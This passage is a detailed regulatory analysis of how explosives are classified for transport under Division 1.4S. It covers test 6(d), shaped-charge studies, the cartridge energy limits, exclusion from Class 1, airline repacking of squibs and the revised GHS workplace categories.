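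The meaning of "hazardous effects" remained open to dispute. IHMM, an American body that certifies hazardous materials managers, summarized the sub-committee's July 2025 session (IHMM, 2025). While discussing sporting ammunition, the working group considered using GHS definitions to clarify the 6(d) criteria. Support was mixed, partly because the GHS has no tests for how severe an effect is. Several competent authorities wanted the same approach for all 1.4S goods.

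### Fifty charges in a fibreboard box

Canada's 2007 draft includes one example result, for a fibreboard box of 50 open-faced shaped charges in two layers. Each charge held 19 g of RDX, or 950 g in total. The testers fired one charge with a detonator and 6 cm of detonating cord (a flexible tube filled with explosive). The explosion made a hole in the steel plate, destroyed the package and scattered the charges. The draft lists the result as "Not 1.4.S".

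A charge that detonates leaves only fragments, so the scattered charges mean that most of the 50 probably did not go off. If only the first one did, the explosion used 19 g of the 950 g in the box, or 2%. That is a good result by the standard of tests 6(a) and 6(b), since the packaging seems to have prevented a mass explosion. If the charges also burned quietly in the bonfire, the box could have qualified for 1.4S before 2009.

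The result would be the same under either set of criteria, because the plate had a hole in it and the box threw out its contents. The competent authority may allow for the initiator's effect if it is large compared with the article's. This allowance would hardly help here, since a common detonating cord holds about 10 g of explosive per metre, so 6 cm would add only about 0.6 g to the detonator's own charge.

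Better packaging could help some articles qualify for 1.4S, but it helps less with shaped charges. A jet that pierces a well's steel lining will also pierce 3 mm of steel and a cardboard wall. Packers can place charges face to face, so that the jet from one hits another. Weiss and colleagues point out that the second charge then detonates as well, which doubles the explosion. With two of the 19 g charges, the box would have to contain the explosion of 38 g.

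### Special provision 347

Special provision 347 of the United Nations Model Regulations requires test 6(d) for certain 1.4S entries, including those for shaped charges, commercial explosive charges, detonators and power device cartridges (which use a small explosive charge to do mechanical work). A shipper may use one of these entries only if the test has shown that the package confines any hazardous effects.

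The United States introduced the requirement on 1 July 2011 for aircraft, 1 January 2012 for ships, and 1 January 2014 for domestic road and rail, according to *Special provisions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. A person approved by PHMSA must perform or witness the test, and PHMSA must issue a new or revised approval before the article can travel under the new rule. For the listed articles, the provision adds the strict confinement requirement that the American definition of 1.4S lacks.

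By Canada's argument, an article that could not pass the test had been wrongly classified all along, but American shippers could still send it by road as 1.4S until the end of 2013, more than seven years after Canada reported its firings. The delay gave makers time to test and repackage their products, and the requirement applied first to the most restrictive mode of transport.

An article's approval covers a particular packaging arrangement. Boeing, which sells aircraft spare parts, had for years copied other manufacturers' packaging without repeating test 6(d). A manager called this "piggybacking" on the maker's approval. When an experienced employee decided to retire, the team that took over his work questioned the practice, and Boeing asked for a ruling.

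The case concerned Pacific Scientific's power device cartridges for airline escape systems. Under the approval, revised in May 2012, each cartridge goes into a plastic bag inside an aluminium foil bag, and then into a fibreboard tube with walls at least 0.38 inches (about 1 cm) thick. A fibreboard box holds up to 20 tubes in a four-by-five array, either between flame-retardant spacers half an inch (1.3 cm) thick or in a tray that keeps them upright.

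PHMSA (2021) replied that Boeing could copy this arrangement without a new test, even with fewer than 20 tubes, as long as it met every condition in the approval and identified the cartridge by its maker and part number. The outer box had to be of the same general type, but its fibreboard could differ if the difference would not affect the classification. A change that would affect the test results would create a "new explosive", which needs its own classification.

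This reading brings American practice on new packaging closer to the international rule, but it leaves the shipper with a difficult decision. Boeing had to decide whether a different grade of cardboard would change a test result. It hoped to avoid running the test, which was the most reliable way to find out. Using the grade already tested would remove the uncertainty.

### Can a rule replace the tests?

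The study by Weiss and colleagues also came from a wish to avoid repeated testing. American authorities used to classify shaped charges in families, according to the weight of explosive in one charge and its similarity to designs already tested. A maker could change the material or thickness of the case without another test. The Department of Transportation could find no scientific basis for this and stopped it in 2011, after which new designs had to go through series 6. PHMSA funded the study to find out whether a rule based on a charge's design could safely replace those tests.

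Weiss and colleagues studied the boundary between 1.1D and 1.4D, which they treated as the only two codes for oil well charges. The study did not include test 6(d). They surveyed roughly 675 charges from five American vendors and reported no third category for 1.4S.

In one set of experiments, the researchers compared two designs with about 23 g of the explosive HMX, one in a zinc case and the other in steel. They tried to set off each design with a nearby explosion or a fast steel fragment.

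| What hit the charge | Zinc case | Steel case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 g of plastic explosive, touching | detonated in both trials | partial reaction in one trial |
| 22 g of plastic explosive, with a gap | no detonation in three trials at 0.5 or 1 inch | no detonation in one trial at 0.1 inch |
| A 4 g steel fragment from a rifle barrel | detonated in five of six trials | one partial reaction in seven trials |
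| Another shaped charge | no detonation in three trials, one touching and two at 1 inch | not tested |

Both designs held the same weight of the same explosive, but the zinc-cased charge was much easier to set off. A rule based on explosive weight alone would not distinguish between them. However, the zinc-cased charge did not detonate when another charge of the same type went off in contact with it. The rifle fragments travelled at about 850 to 1,360 metres per second, while fragments from the charges had reached only 500 to 790. The dividers in the package would apparently not be needed to prevent a mass explosion with this design, although this is based on a single trial with the charges touching.

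The researchers also burned four boxes, two with alcohol and two with stacks of wood. Each box held 50 steel cylinders in place of live charges, arranged in two layers as in Canada's example. The wood fires released up to about twice as much heat, but the alcohol fires heated the cylinders more, by about 160 °C at the maximum. In one alcohol fire, a metal measuring plate under the box partly shielded the cylinder in the middle of the bottom tray, and that cylinder had reached 271 °C after 20 minutes. In the other, which had no plate, the cylinder in the same position had reached 710 °C. In the wood fires, the flames near the package exceeded 800 °C only when the stacks collapsed, after about 17 minutes. These were small-scale fires, but they suggest that the result of test 6(c) depends partly on details the testers choose, which is a further weakness in a system that had based 1.4S on this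 test alone.

The survey found a simpler pattern, in which a charge's classification mostly followed its explosive mass. Only 46 of the charges were 1.1D, and most of those held 40 to 60 g of explosive. Almost all the others held less than 40 g. The four exceptions were one 1.1D charge below 40 g and three 1.4D charges above it. The ratio of case mass to explosive mass explained all four. The 1.1D charge had a light case, with a ratio of 3.0, while the three 1.4D charges had heavy cases, with ratios of about 6.5. A heavy case breaks into slower fragments and also protects the charge from its neighbours.

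Weiss and colleagues drafted a rule from this pattern. Charges above 45 g would be 1.1D, and those below 40 g would be 1.4D if the ratio was at least 3.5. Between 40 and 45 g, a ratio below 4.5 would mean 1.1D, and one above 6 would mean 1.4D. For example, a 42 g charge with a 168 g case has a ratio of 4.0 and would be 1.1D. With a 273 g case, the ratio is 6.5 and the charge would be 1.4D. With a 210 g case, the ratio is 5.0, which the draft rule does not cover.

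The fit is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because the researchers drew the rule's lines using the same charges it then sorts. The data also leave out many failures. Makers often improve a design that fails the fire test and retest it until it gets the code they want, so the failed version never appears in a catalogue. The survey had little information on case materials or the spacing of the charges, although the experiments showed that both matter. Weiss and colleagues recommended more data and larger tests before anyone used the rule.

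A rule of this kind would be even harder to write for 1.4S. Explosive weight and case mass can help predict whether one charge will set off the next, but whether the jet gets out of the box also depends on which way the charge points and what lies in front of it.

### Jet perforating guns

In a well, shaped charges are fired from a jet perforating gun, a carrier that holds many charges along a detonating cord. The cord sets them off in quick succession. Spacing and dividers can keep loose charges in a box from setting each other off, but in a loaded gun the cord already connects the charges.

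American rules nevertheless allow some loaded guns without detonators to travel as 1.4D. Under special provision 114 in the eCFR, the shaped charges in the guns may contain no more than 90.5 kg (200 pounds) of explosive per vehicle, and the packer must follow packing method US 1. At 23 g per charge, the limit allows about 3,900 charges on one vehicle. The provision itself requires no test result for the gun, so the milder code depends on the quantity limit and the packing method. For guns that travel with electric detonators, special provision 56 requires a device between each detonator and the cord to stop one from setting off the other.

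Austria proposed classification criteria for these guns at the sub-committee's July 2025 session. According to IHMM's summary, many competent authorities did not support the proposal because they expected guns to qualify for 1.4D through the existing tests. They accepted that local approaches could be appropriate where additional measures reduced the risk. They also expected more guns to pass with newer designs. The United States, the Institute of Makers of Explosives and others agreed to keep discussing an update to US 1.

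The sub-committee met again from 30 June to 8 July 2026. Americase's *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026) reports that the most important developments concerned batteries. As of 20 July 2026, the American rules still allowed guns to travel as 1.4D under the 90.5 kg limit and packing method US 1.

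## Small-arms cartridges and safety devices: low hazard without packaging

Most rifle, pistol and shotgun cartridges qualify for a mild hazard code regardless of their packaging, because they are weak outside a gun. Blasting detonators and oil well charges depend on their packaging to qualify, if they can qualify at all. Canada relied on this difference in a 2006 paper to the United Nations, in which it proposed test 6(d), the unconfined package test, for articles with a "packaging-dependent" 1.4S code but not for "inherently" 1.4S goods such as cartridges.

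The code does not show the difference, but the rules on limited quantities, which let small amounts of some dangerous goods travel with lighter marking and paperwork, take it into account. The National Transport Commission's *Requirements for transport of Class 1*, an Australian fact sheet, lists the conditions that the United Nations sub-committee agreed for explosives. A product must already be 1.4S and have no hazardous effects outside its package in test 6(d). It must also not propagate "independent of packaging", meaning one article must not set off the next even without the box and its dividers. A carton of detonators that relies on dividers would fail this condition. The fact sheet lists three entries that qualify: small-arms cartridges (UN 0012), blank cartridges (UN 0014) and empty cases with primers (UN 0055).

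### Why a loose cartridge is weak

A cartridge consists of a case, a bullet or shot, propellant powder and a primer. The primer is a small cap of sensitive explosive that lights the powder when a firing pin strikes it. In a gun, the chamber fits tightly round the case and keeps it from bursting, so the gas from the burning powder can expand only by pushing the bullet down the barrel. The rising pressure makes the powder burn faster, which raises the pressure further.

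The energy that the bullet gains is roughly

*E* = *PAL*

where *P* is the average gas pressure, *A* the cross-section of the bullet and *L* the distance over which the gas pushes it. A typical 9 mm pistol bullet weighs 8 g and leaves the barrel at about 350 metres per second, which gives it an energy of 490 joules. If the gas pushes it for 10 cm, the average pressure is about 77 megapascals, or some 760 times atmospheric pressure.

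In a loose cartridge, the bullet leaves the case after moving perhaps 5 mm, a twentieth of that distance. Even at the same pressure, the bullet would gain only about 25 joules. The real pressure is much lower, because the unsupported case can split and the gas escapes as soon as the bullet moves.

American Hunter's *Is Loaded Ammo Deadly if it Catches on Fire?* quotes the results of burning tests by Julian Hatcher, a technical expert at the National Rifle Association, and his team. Cases burst and threw bits of brass, but usually not hard enough to endanger life, and the bullets were generally even slower than the cases. Conservation of momentum explains why the bullets were slower. When a cartridge comes apart in the open, the bullet and the case get equal and opposite momentum, so the lighter part moves faster. If the bullet weighs 8 g and the case 4 g, the case gets twice the bullet's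 speed and two thirds of their combined energy.

A cartridge is more dangerous in a loaded gun. According to the firearms magazine Recoil, a chambered round in a fire will go off as if someone had pulled the trigger. The chamber holds in the gas, as a tight container of propellant does. "Inherently 1.4S" therefore means that a cartridge needs no protective packaging, but it still has to be kept out of any container that would make it more dangerous.

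### Fire and impact tests on ammunition

The largest published set of tests is in *Sporting Ammunition and the Firefighter*, a film that the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute (SAAMI), an American industry body, made with the International Fire Chiefs Association. Testers used more than 400,000 rounds, including rifle and pistol cartridges up to .50 calibre. They ignited single cartridges, dropped ammunition from 65 feet (20 m), shot at it, used blasting caps on it, rammed it with a forklift and crushed it with a bulldozer. They also burned it with and without packaging.

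*LIve Free Ballistice*, a document on the website of the Town of Andover, New Hampshire, reproduces the film's main findings. Drops, crushing and friction were unlikely to ignite a cartridge, and one that did ignite did not set off others. Ammunition fires were noisy, but the projectiles had little energy, and plasterboard largely stopped them at short distances. Ammunition without packaging burned no more fiercely than it did in packaging, and it did not explode.

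That last comparison is the most relevant to Canada's distinction. If the boxes had been keeping the cartridges from setting each other off, a fire without boxes should have been worse. According to AccurateShooter's *How Ammunition Reacts in a Fire*, the bonfire alone contained 28,000 boxed rounds soaked in diesel. A mass explosion at that scale would have been hard to miss.

The tests in the film also covered firefighting, which is part of the 1.4S definition. According to Recoil, firefighters in protective clothing entered a room where more than 100,000 rounds were burning and put out the fire within 10 seconds, unharmed. They also put out a fire in a truck trailer loaded with about 250,000 rounds. In a smaller trial, the shot from a 12-gauge shell that went off outside a gun did not penetrate cardboard 7 inches (18 cm) away.

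SAAMI represents manufacturers, so it has an interest in these results, and its film was made for firefighters and is not a classification report. Ammunition at the centre of a large stack also has little time to heat up when a crew puts the fire out in 10 seconds. But the findings agree with Hatcher's and with the physics, and they cover many more kinds of accident than the standard tests do.

### A test for single cartridges

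The United Nations Manual has a special test for cartridges that are candidates for UN 0012. The United Nations' *Consolidated list of adopted texts* (2014) introduced it as an addition to the bonfire test or a replacement for it. It measures the energy of a projectile from one cartridge, with no packaging to slow it down:

1. The testers support the cartridge against a fixed anvil block, so that the case cannot recoil.
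2. They fire the cartridge by its own primer, with a firing pin.
3. They measure the bullet's speed with a high-speed camera or catch the bullet in a ballistic pendulum, a hanging block whose swing shows how much momentum the bullet had.
4. They do this three times. If the bullet never exceeds 8 joules, the cartridge may enter UN 0012, "in the appropriate packaging".

The anvil makes the test more severe than most accidents. In the open, the 4 g case in the earlier example would take two thirds of the energy, but a fixed case takes almost none, so nearly all the energy goes to the bullet. Testers do not need to repeat the test with the bullet fixed and the case free, because experiments showed that the propellant gives the bullet at least as much energy as it gives the case.

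An 8 g bullet with 8 joules of kinetic energy travels at √(2 × 8 / 0.008), or about 45 metres per second. A pistol fires the same bullet about eight times as fast, with about sixty times the energy. If the slower bullet lodged in a pendulum block weighing 1 kg, the block would rise by only about 6 mm, so the measurement has to be precise.

The bonfire test sets the same 8-joule limit for metal fragments. A cartridge can thus qualify for the same code as a boxed detonator in a test without packaging, although the rules still prescribe packaging for transport.

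However, firing one cartridge cannot show whether it would set off its neighbours, so the 2014 text limits the test to cartridges whose main hazard is known to be projection, for example from earlier tests on similar articles. The test therefore depends on already knowing that such cartridges do not explode together. It remains in the seventh edition of the Manual as the United Nations' *Ballistic projection energy test for cartridges, small arms (UN 0012)* (2019).

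### SAAMI's proposal and the double standard

In 2025 SAAMI asked the United Nations sub-committee to review the criteria for UN 0012. According to the IHMM summary of the July 2025 session, the working group on explosives supported more research into how fragment impacts injure people, for example by modifying the single-cartridge test. But some authorities warned against "introducing a double standard for 1.4S criteria".

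The case for a review is that energy alone is a crude measure of harm. If a .22 bullet (about 5.7 mm across) and a .50 bullet (about 12.7 mm) both strike nose-on with 8 joules, the smaller one delivers about 0.31 joules per square millimetre of its cross-section and the larger one about 0.06. The smaller bullet would probably penetrate skin more easily, though both have the same energy, exactly at the limit. The American penetration experiments that a United Nations group discussed in 1987 addressed the same question.

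A better measure might admit some cartridges with large, blunt bullets that now exceed 8 joules, and exclude others that now pass. Applying it only to cartridges would be hard to justify. If a 10-joule bullet is acceptable because it is blunt, so is an equally blunt 10-joule fragment from a power device. A firefighter also cannot tell from the 1.4S label on a box which limit its contents met.

Cartridges already get some special treatment, including their own test and relief for limited quantities, and they do not need test 6(d) to qualify for UN 0012. But these rules change the testing method or the transport conditions, not the 8-joule limit. A separate limit for cartridges would change what the code means. Applying a harm-based measure to everything in 1.4S would avoid the double standard but would also reopen many other classifications.

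### Leaving Class 1

A 1.4S product is still legally an explosive, however mild it is. To avoid the rules for explosives altogether, a maker has to get the article excluded from Class 1, which requires testing it without its packaging.

The United Nations Model Regulations (2019) allow exclusion if three unpackaged articles meet a set of limits. Testers set off each article separately, by its own igniter or an external one, so that it functions as designed.

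| Effect | Limit for exclusion from Class 1 |
|---|---|
| Surface temperature | no more than 65 °C, apart from a momentary spike of up to 200 °C |
| Casing and movement | no rupture or fragmentation of the casing, and neither the article nor any detached part moves more than 1 m |
| Noise | a peak of no more than 135 dB(C) at a distance of 1 m |
| Flash or flame | unable to ignite a sheet of paper (80 g/m², give or take 10) that touches the article |
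| Smoke, fumes or dust | visibility in a 1 m³ chamber falls by no more than 50% |

The C in dB(C) is a weighting that keeps most of the low-frequency sound in the measurement. A peak of 135 decibels is a pressure of about 112 pascals, roughly a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. To check the smoke limit, the testers put a light meter one metre from a constant light source and measure how much the reading drops. They may skip this measurement if they saw little or no smoke in the other tests.

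These limits follow the definition of Class 1, which excludes devices whose accidental ignition during transport causes no external effect by "projection, fire, smoke, heat or loud noise". They also make exclusion much harder to obtain than a 1.4S classification. For instance, the sheet of paper is 25 cm from the box in Test 6(d), but against the article in the exclusion test.

An 8 g bullet with a two-hundredth of the energy that UN 0012 allows could fail the exclusion test. Ignoring air resistance and bouncing, an object launched from the ground at 45° lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. To land within the test's limit of 1 m, it has to be slower than about 3.1 metres per second. At that speed, the bullet has an energy of about 0.04 joules.

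Two notes cover cases that a test in the open could miss. If an external fire might weaken the article, the testers should also check the limits in a fire test, for example at a heating rate of 80 °C per minute. The competent authority may also require a packaged test if the article might be more dangerous in its package, for example because the box traps heat or holds the articles close enough to set each other off.

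### Why exclusion needs a test of the bare article

Within Class 1, a low-hazard classification such as 1.4S can depend on packaging because the approval can specify the packaging and the outer mark warns handlers that the contents are explosive. An article outside Class 1 has neither protection. A warehouse can tip it into a bin with many others, or a retailer can post it in a padded envelope, without breaking any rule on explosives. If the article had passed only because of a strong box, it would remain exempt after someone threw the box away.

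The rules for packaged substances support this explanation. When a substance such as musk xylene leaves Class 1, it is still a dangerous good, so its new entry can keep the condition about packaging. An article that leaves Class 1 may have no other dangerous property, so there may be no new entry in which to state the condition.

Car safety devices also fit this pattern, under a separate rule. Special provision 280 of the Model Regulations covers airbag inflators, seat-belt pretensioners and similar devices, many of which contain a small pyrotechnic charge. Such a device can move from Class 1 to Class 9, the class for miscellaneous dangerous goods, if it passes a bonfire test as shipped, without exploding, breaking up or seriously hindering firefighters. It does not have to meet the five limits in the table, but it keeps a UN number and a hazard label.

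Class 1 also includes articles made to produce a practical explosive or pyrotechnic effect, so a competent authority considering an exclusion has to take into account an article's purpose as well as its test results. In a July 2025 discussion of this definition, all the competent authorities recognised the importance of regulating intentional explosives by definition, according to IHMM.

They also recognised that some products meet the definition but belong in another class, because they contain little explosive or benefit society. The working group asked the sub-committee whether certain mine-clearing devices deserved special consideration for this reason. These devices contain thermite, a mixture that burns at a very high temperature, or similar insensitive compositions. The argument from social benefit concerns the burden of regulation more than the hazard, because a humanitarian purpose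 does not change how much heat or noise a device produces.

### Protective features built into an article

Removing the packaging is simple if everyone agrees where the packaging ends and the article begins. Suppose a small charge drives a pin out of a metal body to release a latch, and the maker screws on a steel cap that catches the pin. The device passes all five limits with the cap on, because nothing leaves it, but fails with the cap off, because the pin flies several metres. The test result therefore depends on whether the cap counts as part of the article or as packaging.

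The Council on Safe Transportation of Hazardous Articles (COSTHA), an industry association, raised this problem at the July 2025 session in a paper on protective features. According to COSTHA's summary of the session, published by IHMM, the authorities disagreed about whether testers should remove such a "mitigating feature" before an exclusion test.

The argument for leaving the cap on during the test is that the rules are meant to make transport safe. If the device always travels with its cap, a test without it measures the hazard of something no carrier will handle. The United Nations criteria also require an article to function in its "designed mode", and the cap is part of the design.

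Protective features affect classification elsewhere in the Model Regulations. Two effective protective features can move an article with a primary explosive from compatibility group B to group D. Authorities should likewise consider the number of independent safety features when they assess the reliability of fuzes. Manufacturers would also have less reason to fit a cap if it never affected the classification.

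Some countries, however, use the Model Regulations for more than transport. IHMM mentions security and safe storage. A thief who wants the charge can unscrew the cap, and a technician may remove it in a workshop. An authority that relies on the same classification in these situations has good reason to ask what the device does without its cap.

The credit for protective features in group D is also a weak precedent for exclusion, because a group D article stays in Class 1 and still has to qualify for its division, while exclusion removes all the explosives controls. If a removable cap counts as part of the article, a maker could bolt a strong box around a device and call the box a protective feature, which would defeat the purpose of testing without packaging.

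The case for counting a feature is strongest when nobody can remove it without destroying the device, as with a thick casing welded around the charge. A screw-on cap is closer to packaging, even if the maker supplies it. A rule that distinguished the two would answer much of the objection about workshops and theft, but it would need a test of how firmly a feature is attached, which the five limits do not provide.

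The working group agreed that listing mitigating features in approval documents would be valuable. The list of 15 kinds of information that the United Nations adopted for these documents in 2014 already covers packaging. Adding an entry for built-in protection would let an inspector check whether a device still has the cap it had when it passed testing.

This would help most with articles that remain explosives. In the 2019 edition, the provision on these documents applies when an authority assigns a product to Class 1, and the listed items are only examples of what a document may contain. An article excluded from Class 1 because of its cap might therefore have no document where the cap could be recorded. The group invited detailed comments so that COSTHA could draft a proposal to make national practices more consistent.

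### A proposed division for low-hazard articles

An article can narrowly fail the exclusion test, for instance by being slightly too hot or too loud, and still seem out of place among explosives. The United States has proposed splitting Class 9 into four divisions, one of which, Division 9.3, would cover such low-hazard energetic articles. After discussions at the two previous sessions, the American delegation brought draft regulatory text to the session of 30 June to 8 July 2026.

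According to Americase, experts cautiously supported creating a new division but wanted objective, performance-based criteria first. Many saw a gap in the rules for modern articles that contain a little energetic material but do not function as explosives. One example might be a battery with a small pyrotechnic switch that cuts the current in a crash.

The delegates discussed three groups of articles that the division might include, and each would raise a different problem:

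- **Named 1.4S articles.** Some of these owe their code to their packaging, so the new division would have to keep the packaging conditions or leave such articles out.
- **Articles that fail the exclusion criteria but pose minimal risk in transport.** These would need a second, looser set of limits, and someone would have to decide how much heat, noise or movement to allow.
- **Safety devices under special provision 280.** These are already in Class 9, so the change would mainly give them a more specific label.

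The experts also had not settled whether to call the division "low hazard" or "low risk". Hazard usually means the harm something can do, while risk also includes how likely that harm is. A device that could throw a pin across a room but almost never loses its cap might be low risk without being low hazard. The name could therefore affect how the criteria treat protective features.

Another open question was whether the label should show the exploding bomb symbol, since the articles would no longer count as explosives. Leaving it out would avoid alarming people about a minor hazard, but fire crews would have no quick way to tell that a box contained energetic material.

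The sub-committee asked its working group on explosives to discuss possible criteria. The working group replied that it needed further guidance from the sub-committee to make progress on the technical questions. The sub-committee took no decision. The United States said it would submit another proposal to the next session, scheduled for 23 November to 1 December 2026. Any amendments adopted there could enter the 25th edition of the Model Regulations.

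## Explosives after unpacking: repacked squibs and the revised GHS categories

Many explosives leave their transport box long before anyone uses them. A wholesaler splits up a delivery, or an airline puts the contents on a shelf and sends out a few at a time. If the 1.4S code depended on the box, it may no longer apply to the explosives on the shelf or in their next package.

The Dangerous Goods Panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which drafts the rules for air transport, has discussed this problem since 2024. E. Gillett, Qatar's member of the panel, raised it after finding during inspections that airline stores often repack explosives.

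### Forty squibs in a steel cupboard

An aircraft's engine fire bottle holds extinguishing agent under pressure. A squib is a small explosive cartridge that opens the bottle when an electric current fires it. *Procedures for the Classification of Explosives* (Gillett, 2025) describes an airline store that receives 40 squibs in one fibreboard box (UN code 4G). The staff record the squibs in the inventory, unpack them and put them in a steel cupboard.

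Later, another site needs a few squibs, and the original box may be gone. The shipper looks up the UN number, shipping name and division in the inventory and remembers that the squibs came in a fibreboard box. The packing instruction permits a 4G box, so the shipper picks one that fits.

The shipper has followed the packing instruction but may still have broken the conditions of the classification. The classification may allow any 4G box or only one particular design, and the inventory does not show which. Gillett (2024) notes in *Procedures for the Classification of Explosives* that classifications often specify the packaging by its manufacturer and design reference. The approval that Boeing asked PHMSA about even specified the thickness of the fibreboard tube around each cartridge.

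To earn a 4G code, a box has to survive being dropped and stacked. For Packing Group II, the strength grade in Gillett's example, the drop is from 1.2 m. These tests don't involve setting off the contents, so two boxes can both be 4G even if only one of them would contain a squib that fired.

A smaller consignment is not necessarily safer. Four squibs contain a tenth as much explosive as 40, which limits the worst explosion. But in a smaller box, each squib may be closer to the wall. By the cube-root rule for blast, halving the distance to the wall has the same effect on peak pressure as eight times as much explosive at the original distance. If the original box had cushioning or dividers and the new one does not, fragments reach the wall faster and the squibs may touch.

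The old code could still be correct, because a weak squib might qualify for 1.4S in almost any box, but the shipper cannot tell from the code whether this squib is that weak.

### Why passenger aircraft raise the stakes

Among explosives, only 1.4S goods may normally travel as cargo on passenger aircraft. Many airlines repeat this limit in their own conditions. *Dangerous Goods*, a page from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives an example in which an airline accepts no Class 1 explosives except Division 1.4S.

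An airline whose aircraft is grounded until it gets a new squib has good reason to ship one on the next passenger flight. If the squib no longer qualifies for group S in its new box, it should not be on that flight. Misclassifying it would matter little on a lorry, but here it could put a prohibited explosive beneath passengers.

A flight crew can also do less about an accident than a lorry driver, who can stop and walk away. The crew generally cannot reach the lower hold, let alone unload it, so it is especially important in the air that an intact package confines any hazardous effects. A test 6(d) result for the original package provides little assurance about a box the storekeeper chose later.

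### Who classifies, and who has to check

Gillett's 2024 paper first addressed the more basic question of whether a shipper could classify explosives without a national authority. The air rules implied that an authority had to be involved but did not state this. For instance, they allowed the authority to take the initiator's effect into account in test 6(d), and they mentioned an "applicant for classification" without specifying who had to apply or to whom. The equivalent rules for sea transport explicitly required the competent authority of the country of manufacture to approve the classification before the explosives travelled.

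At the panel's working group meeting in October 2024, members agreed that the air rules were meant to involve a national authority. According to ICAO's record of that meeting, several provisions implied this but none required it. Gillett then drafted two changes for the April 2025 meeting in Delhi, one on the authority's role and one on repacking. A revised version followed for the full panel's meeting in October 2025.

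| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | must have approved, made or agreed the classification | must have conducted, approved or accepted it |
| Repacking | makers and distributors should make the classification available | the shipper will need to verify that the classification permits the new packaging, or repeat the classification procedure |
| Where the repacking text goes | a new paragraph with an explanatory note | an extra sentence in an existing note |

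The April text on repacking was a recommendation and did not specify a form, so a maker could have put the classification on a website. According to ICAO's *Report of the Meeting* (2025), the working group supported both of Gillett's aims but did not agree on the wording. Some members pointed out that certain countries exempt some explosives from classification by an authority. Others worried that the text implied a paper document, or that airlines would demand one with every consignment.

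The draft did not prescribe any form, so the worry about paper misreads it. But a recommendation could still become a requirement at the cargo counter without anyone intending it. An employee who refuses a box because a document is missing takes little risk, while the shipper may have an aircraft waiting for the part.

*Procedures for the Classification of Explosives* (Gillett, 2025), prepared for the October meeting, described a compromise that interested members had worked out informally. The clause on national authorities does not specify which country's authority must act. It is also meant to cover countries that let shippers assign a default classification to small-arms ammunition, or let a private body issue a temporary classification so that an explosive can travel to a test site.

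The informal group thought the new sentence on repacking would achieve its purpose without a recommendation to share the classification. The sentence would certainly make the shipper's position clearer, since the storekeeper could no longer reasonably assume that one 4G box is as good as another. However, the storekeeper would have to check a classification that the text does not require the maker or wholesaler to provide. The squib example shows the need for both access to the information, which the April version dealt with, and a duty to use it, which the October version dealt with.

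Repeating the classification is not realistic for a few spare parts. Suppose the airline packs four squibs in each five-litre box. The fire test usually needs at least 0.15 m³ of packages, which would take 30 boxes holding 120 squibs. That is three times the original delivery, and the other tests would use up more. The airline would do better to keep the original packaging, or to store a copy of the classification with the stock record and buy the packaging it specifies.

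Gillett proposed the changes for the 2027–2028 edition of ICAO's *Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air*. After the October meeting, ICAO's Council approved amendments to "facilitate transport" for that edition. The explosives paper came under a different agenda item, on safety risks specific to aviation, so this approval does not show that the repacking sentence was adopted. ICAO's shop listed the *Technical Instructions* with a September 2026 publication date. Even without the new sentence, a new type of packaging can count as a new product that needs its own classification.

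### The transport code in the workplace

The squibs in the cupboard are not in transport, so their GHS workplace label matters more than their transport code. Until its ninth edition (2021), the GHS divided explosives into the same six divisions as transport law, plus a category for explosives too unstable for normal handling.

The old GHS labels applied the transport classification even after workers had unpacked the explosives. The 1 g detonator in the earlier example was 1.1B in one carton and 1.4S in another. The label for the first had the signal word "Danger" and a statement about mass explosion, while the label for the second had the milder word "Warning" and a statement about fire or projection. Two workers could therefore be holding identical detonators, each capable of taking off their fingers, while following labels that described very different hazards.

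Classification as packaged could also overstate the hazard after unpacking. A single detonator cannot mass-explode, even if a full carton might, so a worker with one on the bench would learn little from a mass explosion warning.

The European Union tried to deal with opened packages in its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), which Britain retained after leaving the EU. Under the older rule, explosives that are unpacked, or repacked in anything other than the original or similar packaging, must be tested again. They carry the mass explosion warning until someone shows that a milder label is right.

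The rule allows for the possibility that the old result may not hold, but it is hard to follow literally. A mechanic who takes one squib out of its bag to install it has unpacked an explosive, but a new series of tests would make no sense. The series 6 tests also require a package, which a squib on a bench doesn't have. Somebody must also decide what counts as "similar" packaging, the same difficulty Gillett's storekeeper faces with two 4G boxes.

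### Is explosive hazard intrinsic?

The GHS is meant to classify chemicals by their intrinsic hazardous properties, meaning those that belong to the substance itself. Toxicity fits this principle well. Someone is less likely to swallow cyanide stored in a steel drum than in a paper bag, but the lethal dose is the same.

The hazard of an explosive is harder to separate from its surroundings, because confinement and spacing can determine whether it burns or explodes and how much of it reacts at once. Even after unpacking, its hazard still depends on the amount, the arrangement and the new surroundings, so there is no single "true" hazard to measure. By this argument, it was a mistake to treat a division as a property of the product, because a division describes a configuration.

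Anyone committed to the GHS principle of classifying substances by their intrinsic properties has two good reasons to object to classifying explosives as packaged. First, explosives have some intrinsic properties that a classification could use instead, such as the energy they release per gram and how hard a blow it takes to set them off. Second, if packaging can lower an explosive's hazard category, a maker of acid might reasonably ask for a lower category for acid sold in a strong bottle.

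Classifying explosives by energy content would not work well. A gram of dry wood releases about 15 kilojoules when it burns, more than three times the energy of a gram of detonating TNT. TNT releases its energy much faster, and for many explosives that speed depends on confinement. Sensitivity is more useful because it indicates how easily an accident starts, but it is a poor guide to how far the effects reach.

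The comparison with acid is harder to dismiss. A bottle only keeps the acid away from people, while a divider changes the explosion itself by limiting it to one article. That is a sound reason to treat dividers differently from bottles, but a box wall that catches fragments works much as a bottle does. The argument that explosives are special is therefore a stronger reason to give credit for packaging that stops an explosion from spreading than for packaging that catches what comes out.

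### The categories in the ninth edition

The revised chapter 2.1 of the GHS starts from the transport divisions but no longer uses them as the workplace categories. It sorts explosives mainly by whether they have a division and whether they are still in the packaging relevant to that division.

The key term is *primary packaging*, the minimum packaging, within the classified configuration, that the explosive is meant to stay in until use. For a squib, this might be a sealed plastic bag. The fibreboard box and its dividers are not part of it, because a storekeeper removes them long before a mechanic needs the squib.

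| Category | Explosives it covers | Symbol and signal word | Main hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | those with no division, and most of those outside their primary packaging | exploding bomb, "Danger" | Explosive |
| 2A | Divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6, and any in Division 1.4 that do not qualify for 2B or 2C | exploding bomb, "Danger" | Explosive |
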